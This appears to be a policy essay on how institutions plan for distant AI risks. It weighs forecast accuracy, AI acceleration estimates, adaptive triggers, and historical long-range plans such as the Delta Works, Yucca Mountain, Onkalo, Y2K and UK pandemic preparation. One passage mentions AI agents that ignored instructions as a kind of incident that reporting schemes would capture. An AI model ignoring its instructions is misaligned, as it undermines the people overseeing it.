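The result does not rule out a small effect. If each group had about 1,000 people, a comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, so a 2-point fall in the share of worried people could easily go undetected. Reading a few headlines once is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

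People can worry about slow-building harms and distant catastrophes at the same time, but a parliamentary committee has to divide a limited number of hearings between them, and a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors. Public concern may not even influence how they do this, just as American voters' stated support for disaster prevention did not lead them to reward presidents who paid for it.

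### Who gets the money and the hearings?

A regulator might have 100 staff, with 80 working on present harms and 20 on catastrophes. If ministers who fear a catastrophe move 30 people from the first group to the second, the number working on present harms falls by more than a third. If they instead hire 50 new people to work on catastrophes, the share working on present harms still falls, from 80 per cent to 53, but the number stays at 80. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need staff numbers from before and after the change, and preferably from similar regulators whose ministers were not alarmed.

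The available evidence on funding falls well short of showing that either cause crowds out the other. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They give no comparable total for work on present harms, and they are a party to the dispute. Even a large gap between the two totals would not show that one cause had taken money from the other. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, so it might otherwise have spent the alignment money on malaria nets rather than on present AI harms.

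Crowding out is more plausible for legislative time, which is hard to expand. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich was later one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access, but the forums' agenda doesn't suggest that long-term risks displaced other topics. The Senate held nine forums in late 2023. One dealt with long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

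The EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced models began on time, but its rules for AI in hiring did not. Late standards and pressure from businesses caused that delay, so it doesn't show that work on extinction risk distracted regulators from slow-building harms.

Some work would serve both camps. If companies had to report accidents and near misses, officials could learn about biased decisions as well as AI agents that ignored instructions. Yet the World Internet Conference's researchers found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they examined had reasonably stable arrangements for such reports. Neither camp's priorities easily explain this gap, since both would use the reports.

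## How far ahead can AI be forecast well enough to plan?

A ten-year planning window helps only if ten-year forecasts contain some information, and researchers can seldom check whether they do. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score, and others depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more. Some have been fairly accurate, such as a 1980 forecast that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes more slowly than AI, so AI forecasts may not be as accurate.

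### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. Three countries on the nuclear list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had declared themselves nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 other questions had ended in a border change or secession.

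They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

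The researchers compared people's predictions with those of two simple rules. One always predicted no change. The other gave every country the average rate at which events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and period | No change | Average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
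| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear experts' forecasts were still useful 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to the declarations that happened in that time and 9 per cent to those that did not. Border experts did no better than other people, and over 25 years their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than predicting the average rate.

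This test favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give them a reasonable chance. The nuclear results rest on 15 experts and three countries, two of which (Pakistan and North Korea) were obvious candidates. But participants spent only about a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more time.

A steady risk of 20 per cent over five years implies a risk of 36 per cent over ten years and 67 per cent over 25. Most participants whose estimates started at 10 per cent or more raised them too little as the period grew. A government that lengthens its assessment window by asking the same experts for a ten-year estimate may therefore get one that is too low.

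In 1997, the study's nuclear experts gave a 5 per cent chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 per cent. The experts scored better because nobody did, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a person can judge the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

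AI forecasts have a much shorter record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

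Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are hard tests of mathematics and programming, respectively.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
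| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

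The forecasting errors vary widely. Superforecasters' predicted dates were about five months too late for revenue, while those of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were about 28 years too late for mathematics. Todd was more optimistic than most about progress on FrontierMath, but even he did not expect a score of 97 per cent until 2030. AI's effects on the economy surprised people less than the models' abilities did, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

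Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the boldest public predictions. By August 2026, five had come due and four of those had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

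The examples in that list were chosen because they were striking, so they can't show the size of a typical error. Todd's set has a different weakness. Most of his questions depend on the same surprise, that progress sped up in 2024 and did not slow down again. He had forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible at the time. Because his six misses share one cause, they are closer to one miss than to six as evidence, and they don't show that forecasters will underestimate progress over the next decade.

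There is no agreed forecast of long-run danger to check for accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. Superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress, which supports the specialists' pessimism only a little, because someone can expect very fast progress and still think people will survive it.

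### What late forecasts do to a short window

An institution that waits to prepare until a risk falls within its planning horizon relies on someone's estimate of when the risk will arrive. If forecasters consistently think a risk is k times as far away as it is, a horizon of H years gives only H ÷ k years of warning.

Suppose forecasts put every danger twice as far away as it really is, and a safeguard takes four years to put in place. An institution that plans two years ahead would get one year of warning and be exposed for three years, instead of two with accurate forecasts. One that plans five years ahead would get two and a half years of warning and be exposed for a year and a half, although accurate forecasts would have given it enough time to finish the safeguard.

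An institution can also miss a danger completely. In August 2025, an institution that trusted Todd's forecast and planned two years ahead would have expected a FrontierMath score in the high nineties to come within its two-year planning window in 2028. Models reached 94 per cent in September 2026. If that score had marked a dangerous ability, the danger would have arrived before the institution had listed it as a risk.

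Frequent reviews reduce the delay caused by stale forecasts, because forecasters learn. Todd had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were better. But reviews don't shorten the four years it takes to build the safeguard.

The bias isn't certain to last, so an institution that needs five years of warning can't rely on simply doubling its forecast horizon to ten years. The *AI 2027* scenario also shows that a forecaster who corrects heavily for the bias can make the opposite mistake.

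### Old-pace years and calendar years

AI is hard to forecast partly because forecasts are stated in years. When people say that an ability is "four years away", they are usually estimating an amount of progress and assuming it will take about as long as a similar amount took before. If progress speeds up, the ability will arrive in less than four years.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which had risen 1.9 times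 as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings almost two years of progress at the old pace.

METR thought that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI helping with research, but it was very unsure of the figure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. That deals with one of the three innocent explanations in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an earlier article about a single model ahead of the trend. The other two were a fluke and a company catching up with its rivals. A year of data makes a fluke less likely, but catching up is harder to dismiss. When METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, and one of its two explanations was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

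The estimate is fragile in other ways. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and Anthropic's redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The company's models are also approaching the highest level the tests can measure. The title of METR's later review of public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

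It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on several measures beginning around 2024, but cautioned that this may not be true of work that is harder to check. A doubling in the rate of progress on programming tests doesn't mean that models are improving twice as fast at, say, political persuasion.

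No one knows whether the pace will last, either. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once one kind of training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

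If AI progress is s times as fast as it used to be, work on a safeguard that takes L years to prepare has to start when the threat would still be L × s years away at the old pace.

| Pace compared with before | Start a two-year safeguard when the threat is | Start a four-year safeguard when the threat is |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 old-pace years away | 4 old-pace years away |
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 5.2 |
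| 2 times | 4 | 8 |
| 3 times | 6 | 12 |

METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3, so the last three rows are all plausible. They assume that the new pace holds steady. If the pace is already double the old one and keeps doubling every year, the two-year safeguard has to start when the threat is almost nine years away at the old pace.

If AI progress has doubled in speed, an official who still assumes the old pace will expect a threat in four years when it is two years away, even if they are right about how much progress the threat requires. This is one way forecasts come to consistently overestimate how long threats will take to arrive.

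Faster AI may also shorten some lead times. If the pace of AI progress doubles but AI also halves the time it takes to write and test a software filter, work on the filter should start at the same point in AI's development as before. AI won't halve the time it takes to pass a law, construct a building or vet a thousand employees. Many safeguards involve both kinds of work. If a safeguard takes two years, one of them spent on programming, and AI halves the programming time, the safeguard will take 18 months. With progress twice as fast, work should start when the threat would be three years away at the old pace.

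Some harms also develop at the same pace however fast AI improves. A child who learns to read with an AI tutor takes just as long to grow up, and a doctor's unused skills fade just as slowly. Calendar years therefore remain the better unit for harms that depend on how long people have been using AI, while old-pace years suit dangers that begin when a model reaches some level of ability, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

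### Preparing without a date

Nobody should build a schedule on a date that could be off by ten years, and poor forecasts are the usual defence of short planning horizons. But an institution that ignores everything beyond two years is also relying on a forecast. It assumes that later dangers will give enough warning, which is a confident claim about a subject it says it cannot predict.

An institution needs to know less to prepare for a risk than to predict when it will arrive. Suppose a health service needs four years and £1 billion to replace old computers that an AI-assisted attack could shut down. It thinks attackers are equally likely to become capable of this in two years, six years, twelve years or never. Once they are, attacks will cost £300 million a year on average until the new computers are running. The health service can start replacing the old computers now or wait until attackers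 have the capability.

| Attackers become able in | Exposed years if work starts now | Exposed years if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 4 |
| 6 years | 0 | 4 |
| 12 years | 0 | 4 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 3 |

Starting now avoids an average of two and a half years of exposure, worth £750 million. Waiting saves £1 billion if the attackers never become able to carry out the attack, which has a one-in-four chance, so the average saving is £250 million. Waiting also delays the spending in the other cases. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, starting now has a benefit of about £565 million and an extra cost of about £380 million, so it is still the better choice even though the forecast is too imprecise to distinguish two years from twelve.

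A better forecast would still be worth paying for. If the health service knew that the answer was twelve years, it could wait eight years before starting, which would save about £210 million at 3 per cent. The delay might also let it buy better computers.

In this example, the choice depends most on how likely the danger is to arrive at all. If the three dates stay equally likely and there is no discounting, starting now saves more on average than waiting as long as that chance is above one half. At one in ten, starting now would save £100 million on average and waiting would save £900 million.

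### Spending on the wrong threat

Forecasters can be wrong about the kind of danger as well as its date. If a government faces ten threats, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring and each requiring its own expensive safeguard, then on the health service's figures it should start none of the safeguards early.

Early action on a bad forecast can also do harm. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks that prediction as missed. A planner with a two-year horizon would have correctly ignored it. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, who take many years to train.

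In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust attempts to put probabilities on AI catastrophes. They would rather have governments build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They favour measures that help under many possible futures, such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also expect AI to change society over decades because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, which should leave time to adapt.

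The arithmetic supports part of this. If the ten threats are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will arrive. Assuming the same costs and dates as before, a safeguard that worked against all ten would therefore pass the 50 per cent threshold, which none of the threats reaches alone. New hospital computers come close to being such a safeguard. They also keep out ordinary criminals and break down less often, so planners can see that they are useful without knowing which attack is coming.

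A government that invests in resilience still has to plan ahead, because the computers take four years, and so do many other resilience measures. Some harms would also destroy the means of recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change has held up better for the economy, where large effects have yet to appear, than it would for model capabilities. Slow adoption doesn't protect a hospital from an attacker who already has a capable model.

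## What happened when institutions planned for decades or longer?

Governments have made long-range plans for floods, nuclear waste, faulty computers and pandemics, and enough time has passed to see how some of those plans turned out. The useful facts about each plan are how far ahead the planners looked, who had to follow the plan, what funding it received, what the planners prepared for and what they missed.

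### The Dutch and the sea

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned since the 1930s that these dikes were too weak, but the war and postwar rebuilding took priority. Within three weeks, ministers appointed an expert committee. Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and in 1997 engineers finished the last major structure, the Maeslantkering storm surge barrier near Rotterdam.

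The committee wanted the defences of the most populous coast to withstand a water level with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any year. That figure is an annual probability, not a planning horizon of 10,000 years. Over a century, the chance of a higher level is about 1 per cent.

The Netherlands later made long-range planning permanent. A second committee, reporting in 2008, looked to 2100 and beyond. It was not prompted by a sea flood, although high rivers had forced about 250,000 people from their homes in 1995 and Hurricane Katrina was a recent memory. Since 2012 the law has provided for a Delta Commissioner, who every year proposes measures for flood protection, fresh water and land use. Ministers have to put the proposal before parliament, as they did with the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Cabinet response to 2025 Delta Programme* (2024). The whole strategy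 is reviewed every six years. Regional water authorities, which have elected boards, also raise their own taxes, so some of the money doesn't depend on the national budget.

The national money comes from a dedicated fund. According to the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund*, it should have €27.4 billion available until 2050, but the planned measures need €30.8 billion, leaving it about a ninth short. The long planning horizon revealed this gap decades early but has not closed it.

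Work on fresh water has gone badly under the same commissioner and fund. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) examined measures from the programme's first phase (2015 to 2021) and found that nearly three-quarters had fallen behind schedule. Measures for the main rivers and lakes were three years late on average, and late measures almost always cost more than planned. The auditors blamed weak direction by the minister. It may also matter that Dutch law sets safety standards for the dikes, with a deadline of 2050, but has no equivalent for the supply of fresh water, and that no drought has affected Dutch politics the way the 1953 flood did.

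The latest six-yearly review arrived in September 2026, after a summer in which the Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years. The commissioner, Co Verdaas, said spending on water and climate-proofing had to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP to at least 2 per cent, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). He also wants preparations to start now for replacing the Maeslantkering, which is only 29 years old.

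### How an adaptive pathway works

Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century, so Dutch engineers might waste billions by building now for the worst case, or finish too late by waiting for certainty. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) describes how to plan without choosing a forecast, using the Rhine delta as its example. Planners list the measures they could take, work out under what conditions each would stop being good enough, and arrange them in possible sequences. They then monitor signposts, such as the sea level, and start the next measure when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. The Delta Programme adopted the idea under the name "adaptive delta management", according to *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*.

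Take a lake that drains into the sea through sluices at low tide. (The figures here are invented, but the IJsselmeer, the largest Dutch lake, drains this way.) The sluices work until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. Pumps would then cope until it has risen by 80, but they take ten years to plan and build. After that the lake itself has to rise, which means higher dikes all round it and 25 years of work. The trigger for each measure is

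trigger = limit of the present measure − (yearly rise × lead time of the next one)

| Rise per year | Start on the pumps when the sea is up by | Start on the dikes when the sea is up by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 25 cm (year 50) | 67.5 cm (year 135) |
| 1 cm | 20 cm (year 20) | 55 cm (year 55) |
| 2 cm | 10 cm (year 5) | 30 cm (year 15) |

The planners can prepare without knowing which row is right, but they need to measure the sea, keep the later options open (for example, by refusing permission for houses where the higher dikes would go) and have the money ready when a trigger is reached. The September review partly follows this approach. It calls for new pumps at IJmuiden, which the broadcaster NOS says would cost around €2 billion, and only later for pumps on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer.

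A trigger set for a slow rise in sea level comes too late if the sea rises quickly. If planners assumed half a centimetre a year and waited for 25 centimetres, but the sea was rising by 2 centimetres a year, the pumps would be ready seven and a half years after the sluices had become inadequate. So planners have to monitor the speed of the rise as well as its level, but speed is much harder to measure because tides and weather obscure it. It took researchers until around 2022 to find clear evidence that the North Sea had begun to rise faster off the Dutch coast, and they dated the change to the early 1990s.

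AI companies' capability thresholds are the same kind of trigger and have the same weakness. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, for example, was based on an assumed pace of progress.

### Ten thousand years, then a million

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for so long that its planners have set the longest horizons of any public institution. In 1957 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed burying the waste deep underground, but early regulators saw disposal as a technical problem they could solve when they needed to, according to GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors. Only in 1982 did the Nuclear Waste Policy Act make the Department of Energy responsible for disposal. Electricity companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power into a fund, and in return the department was to start taking their waste in January 1998. In 1987 Congress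 told the department to study just one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency required the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository to meet its radiation safety standard for 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had advised in 1995 that the standard should apply at the time of peak risk, "whenever it occurs", and had warned that some important exposures might not happen for several hundred thousand years, according to Physics Today's *Court rules against 10 000 year radiation safety standard at Yucca Mountain*. A repository could therefore meet the EPA's standard and still expose people to its highest doses after the 10,000 years ended.

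The D.C. Circuit Court (2004) struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's 10,000-year period for Yucca Mountain because the law required the agency to follow the National Academy of Sciences' advice. The court did not find the standard unsafe. On 30 September 2008 the agency extended the period to a million years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* describes this as the federal government's first attempt to regulate public health so far ahead.

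People in the distant future still got less protection. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* limits the most exposed people to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, nearly seven times as much.

The government dropped the project less than six months after setting the million-year standard. In March 2009 President Obama's energy secretary announced plans to end it, and a year later the energy department asked to withdraw its licence application. GAO found that the department did this for policy reasons and cited no technical or safety problem. By then the department had spent nearly $15 billion looking for sites and studying Yucca Mountain. Staff at the nuclear regulator later concluded that the repository would meet the applicable standards, but that land and water rights had to be settled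 before construction.

Nevada had always objected to the project, and as a closely fought state it had influence in presidential elections. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate in 2004, had wanted to shut the project down. President Trump asked for money to revive it in three successive budgets, but Congress refused, and he dropped the request from his 2021 budget, which he proposed in an election year. Congress has given the repository no new funding since fiscal year 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), though Yucca Mountain remains the only site the law allows the department to consider.

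The electricity companies' fund didn't save the project, because Congress decided each year how much of it the Department of Energy could spend. The fund held about $25 billion in 2011. The department's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $12 million to look after the fund and keep the empty site safe. Experiments on American voters suggest that people trust money in a trust fund with a fixed purpose, but the money stayed in this fund even though its purpose was fixed.

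About 99,000 tonnes of spent fuel sit at American power plants, and the total grows by about 2,200 tonnes a year. The government owes the plants' owners compensation for missing the 1998 deadline. GAO put the bill at more than $15.4 billion, rising by perhaps $500 million a year after 2020. In January 2026 the department restarted the search for a site by inviting states to volunteer to host nuclear industry campuses that might include one. Twenty-six applied, and the department chose five finalists in July. GAO had found no interested state in 2011, but applying for a campus is still far from accepting a repository.

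### Onkalo

Finland granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository in October 2026. The site, Onkalo, is more than 400 metres down in the rock of Olkiluoto, an island on the west coast. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*, Onkalo's engineers intend it to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years. The American standard covers a period ten times as long.

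In 1983, the Finnish government set a timetable to choose a nuclear waste site by 2000 and begin disposal around 2020. It gave the local council a veto. The council in Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station and the tax revenue from it, voted in favour of hosting the site in 2000, and parliament approved the decision the next year by 159 votes to 3.

Two power companies, TVO and Fortum, produce the waste and own Posiva, the company that will bury it. They are responsible for Posiva's finances, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). Since the 1980s, Finnish law has required nuclear companies to pay into a state fund for future disposal, so a new government can't save money by cancelling the repository.

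Finland divided the disposal of its used nuclear fuel into stages, so in 1983 nobody had to promise anything for 100,000 years, only to finish the next stage. Posiva's operating licence runs to 2070, and the company has to submit a new safety assessment within ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Burial should continue into the 2120s, after which workers will fill in the tunnels and the state will take over responsibility.

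Even so, the project is years late. The radiation regulator, STUK, was supposed to give its opinion by the end of 2023 but gave it in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review* reports that STUK attributed part of the delay to gaps and inconsistencies in Posiva's documents. Burial still has no start date, and STUK has to inspect the site before it can begin.

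Finland also had an easier job. Onkalo will hold at most 6,500 tonnes, about a fifteenth of what America has already accumulated, and Finland has no states that could sue the national government. But federal politics can't fully explain Yucca Mountain, because the United States has buried waste from its nuclear weapons programme at another deep repository, in New Mexico, since 1999, with strong support from the nearby town of Carlsbad.

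### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive, so a program could read "00" as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. Few people acted, partly because they expected the programs to be replaced long before 2000. The US Social Security Administration began repairing its programs in 1989, but most large organisations waited until the second half of the 1990s.

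By the late 1990s, institutions preparing for the Year 2000 computer problem had a known fault and a deadline they could not postpone. Securities regulators made American companies disclose how ready they were. Congress added more than $3 billion of emergency money for federal agencies in 1998, and the federal government spent about $8.5 billion in all. The Commerce Department put the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, though they were rough and included computers that companies would have replaced anyway.

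The Y2K bug broke very little. American intelligence agencies lost data from some spy satellites for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the effort was excessive. Italy, Russia and South Korea started later and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet had few serious failures. Small businesses that had done almost nothing also came through well.

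The comparison with low-spending countries is weaker evidence than it looks. Russia depended less on computers, and countries that started late could install software that American and European companies had already repaired and use others' findings about which machines were safe. They may have done well because others had spent the money. Their results still cast doubt on the claim that every dollar was necessary. If the first tenth of the work prevented nine-tenths of the damage, the programme as a whole was worth doing, but much of the checking was wasted. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar organisations in the same country that had spent different amounts, along with the faults each found in its tests.

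Hardly anyone planned far ahead for the year 2000 problem, so it is a poor example of successful long-range planning. Institutions with ordinary planning horizons of two to four years managed because the date was certain and the repairs could be made in the time left. Some repairs only postponed the problem. A popular shortcut made computers read the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and a few of the systems that used it failed in January 2020.

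### A plan for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials assessed pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk, according to Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the public inquiry she chairs. In 2018 civil servants told a new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that there was a 3 per cent chance of a pandemic in any year and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people.

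Both of their planning horizons were long enough that the risk of a pandemic would justify a good deal of preparation, given the scale of the disaster. The main assessment of emergencies covered the next five years, and another, of wider threats to national security, covered the next twenty. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of a pandemic is 14 per cent over five years and 46 per cent over twenty.

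Between 2006 and 2013, the government also spent more than £500 million on influenza drugs, which do not work against coronaviruses.

The officials had two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people and any other new disease would kill 200. Nothing in the assessment resembled Covid-19, which went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK. The health department had based the second scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which spread much less easily than Covid-19. Its expert committee had cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or harm of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak. Without an estimate, a larger outbreak of this kind was left out of the plans.

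In the influenza scenario, officials also assumed that the disease would spread. They planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths, and gave little thought to stopping infection. They assumed that contact tracing would control the smaller outbreak of a few thousand cases, but Britain's plan for thirty million influenza cases did not include tracing.

Rehearsals had exposed some of this. Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016. Its conclusion was that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", as quoted in The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Earlier that year, a smaller exercise, Alice, had simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus. Officials then put much of the follow-up work on hold to prepare for leaving the European Union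 without a deal on a set date.

Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017, wrote to the prime minister in his first year in the post to say that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention. He told the inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record". Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the assessments, defended the approach. She said officials couldn't plan for everything and her unit lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. It relied on building abilities it could adapt quickly.

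This defence is fair in principle, and Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. But a country can adapt only the abilities it already has, and Britain had no system for testing and tracing that it could expand. Hallett also rejects the claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, since SARS and MERS had both appeared within the previous twenty years. After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 it was testing far more people than Britain.

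### What made plans last?

| Plan | Horizon | Who had to act | Money | Prepared for | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Delta Programme | 2050, with a view to 2100 | Ministers and water authorities, by law | National fund and regional taxes | Floods | Timely work on fresh water |
| Yucca Mountain | 10,000 years, then 1 million | Energy department, by law | A fund that Congress controlled | Leaks of radiation | Nevada's consent |
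| Onkalo | At least 100,000 years | The companies that made the waste, by law | Paid by those companies | Leaks of radiation | Its 2020 start |
| Year 2000 repairs | Mostly 2 to 4 years | Every owner of a computer | Hundreds of billions of dollars | One known fault | Some later dates |
| UK pandemic planning | 5 and 20 years | Health department and local services | Drugs and supplies for influenza | Influenza | A pandemic of another kind |

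The plan with the longest horizon in the table has produced no repository, while the plan with the shortest met its deadline. Horizons still matter, because a two-year plan would never have produced Onkalo or the Delta Works. But something other than length must have determined which of the long plans survived.

Every plan had money, so the amount explains less about the outcomes than who could stop the funding. Dutch water authorities raise their own taxes, and Finnish power companies have to pay no matter who is in government, but each new Congress could decline to spend the American nuclear waste fund. American courts also couldn't make Congress pay for a repository, even though they enforced the Nuclear Waste Policy Act and its successors strictly enough to overturn a standard over its time limit.

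Recent disasters do more to explain why long-term plans begin than why they last. The 1953 flood led the Dutch to build the Delta Works, and American voters similarly reward spending after a disaster more than spending before one. But the Dutch programme continues even though few people there now remember the flood, and Finland began its plan without a disaster of its own. Planners can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster, as the British did from SARS.

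A deadline helps most when nobody can postpone it. Finland missed its 2020 deadline, and the United States missed its 1998 deadline. Missing the American deadline was expensive, but taxpayers paid for it and no official was held accountable.

With only five plans that differ in so many ways, nobody could separate the effect of money from that of law, disaster or dates. Successes are also easier to hear about. People visit the Delta Works and make films about Onkalo, but few remember the repositories that American officials tried and failed to open in Kansas and New Mexico around 1970. Someone who studied only the famous successes might conclude that a dedicated fund makes plans last, because they would miss Yucca Mountain, which had such a fund and still stalled.

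Nuclear waste is a fairer sample because every country with nuclear power faces the same problem, however well it has planned. About thirty countries have reactors, but seventy years after the first power stations opened, only one has licensed a spent-fuel repository to operate. Some of the others started late or have little waste, and Sweden has begun building a repository, but a plan of this length still has poor odds of success.

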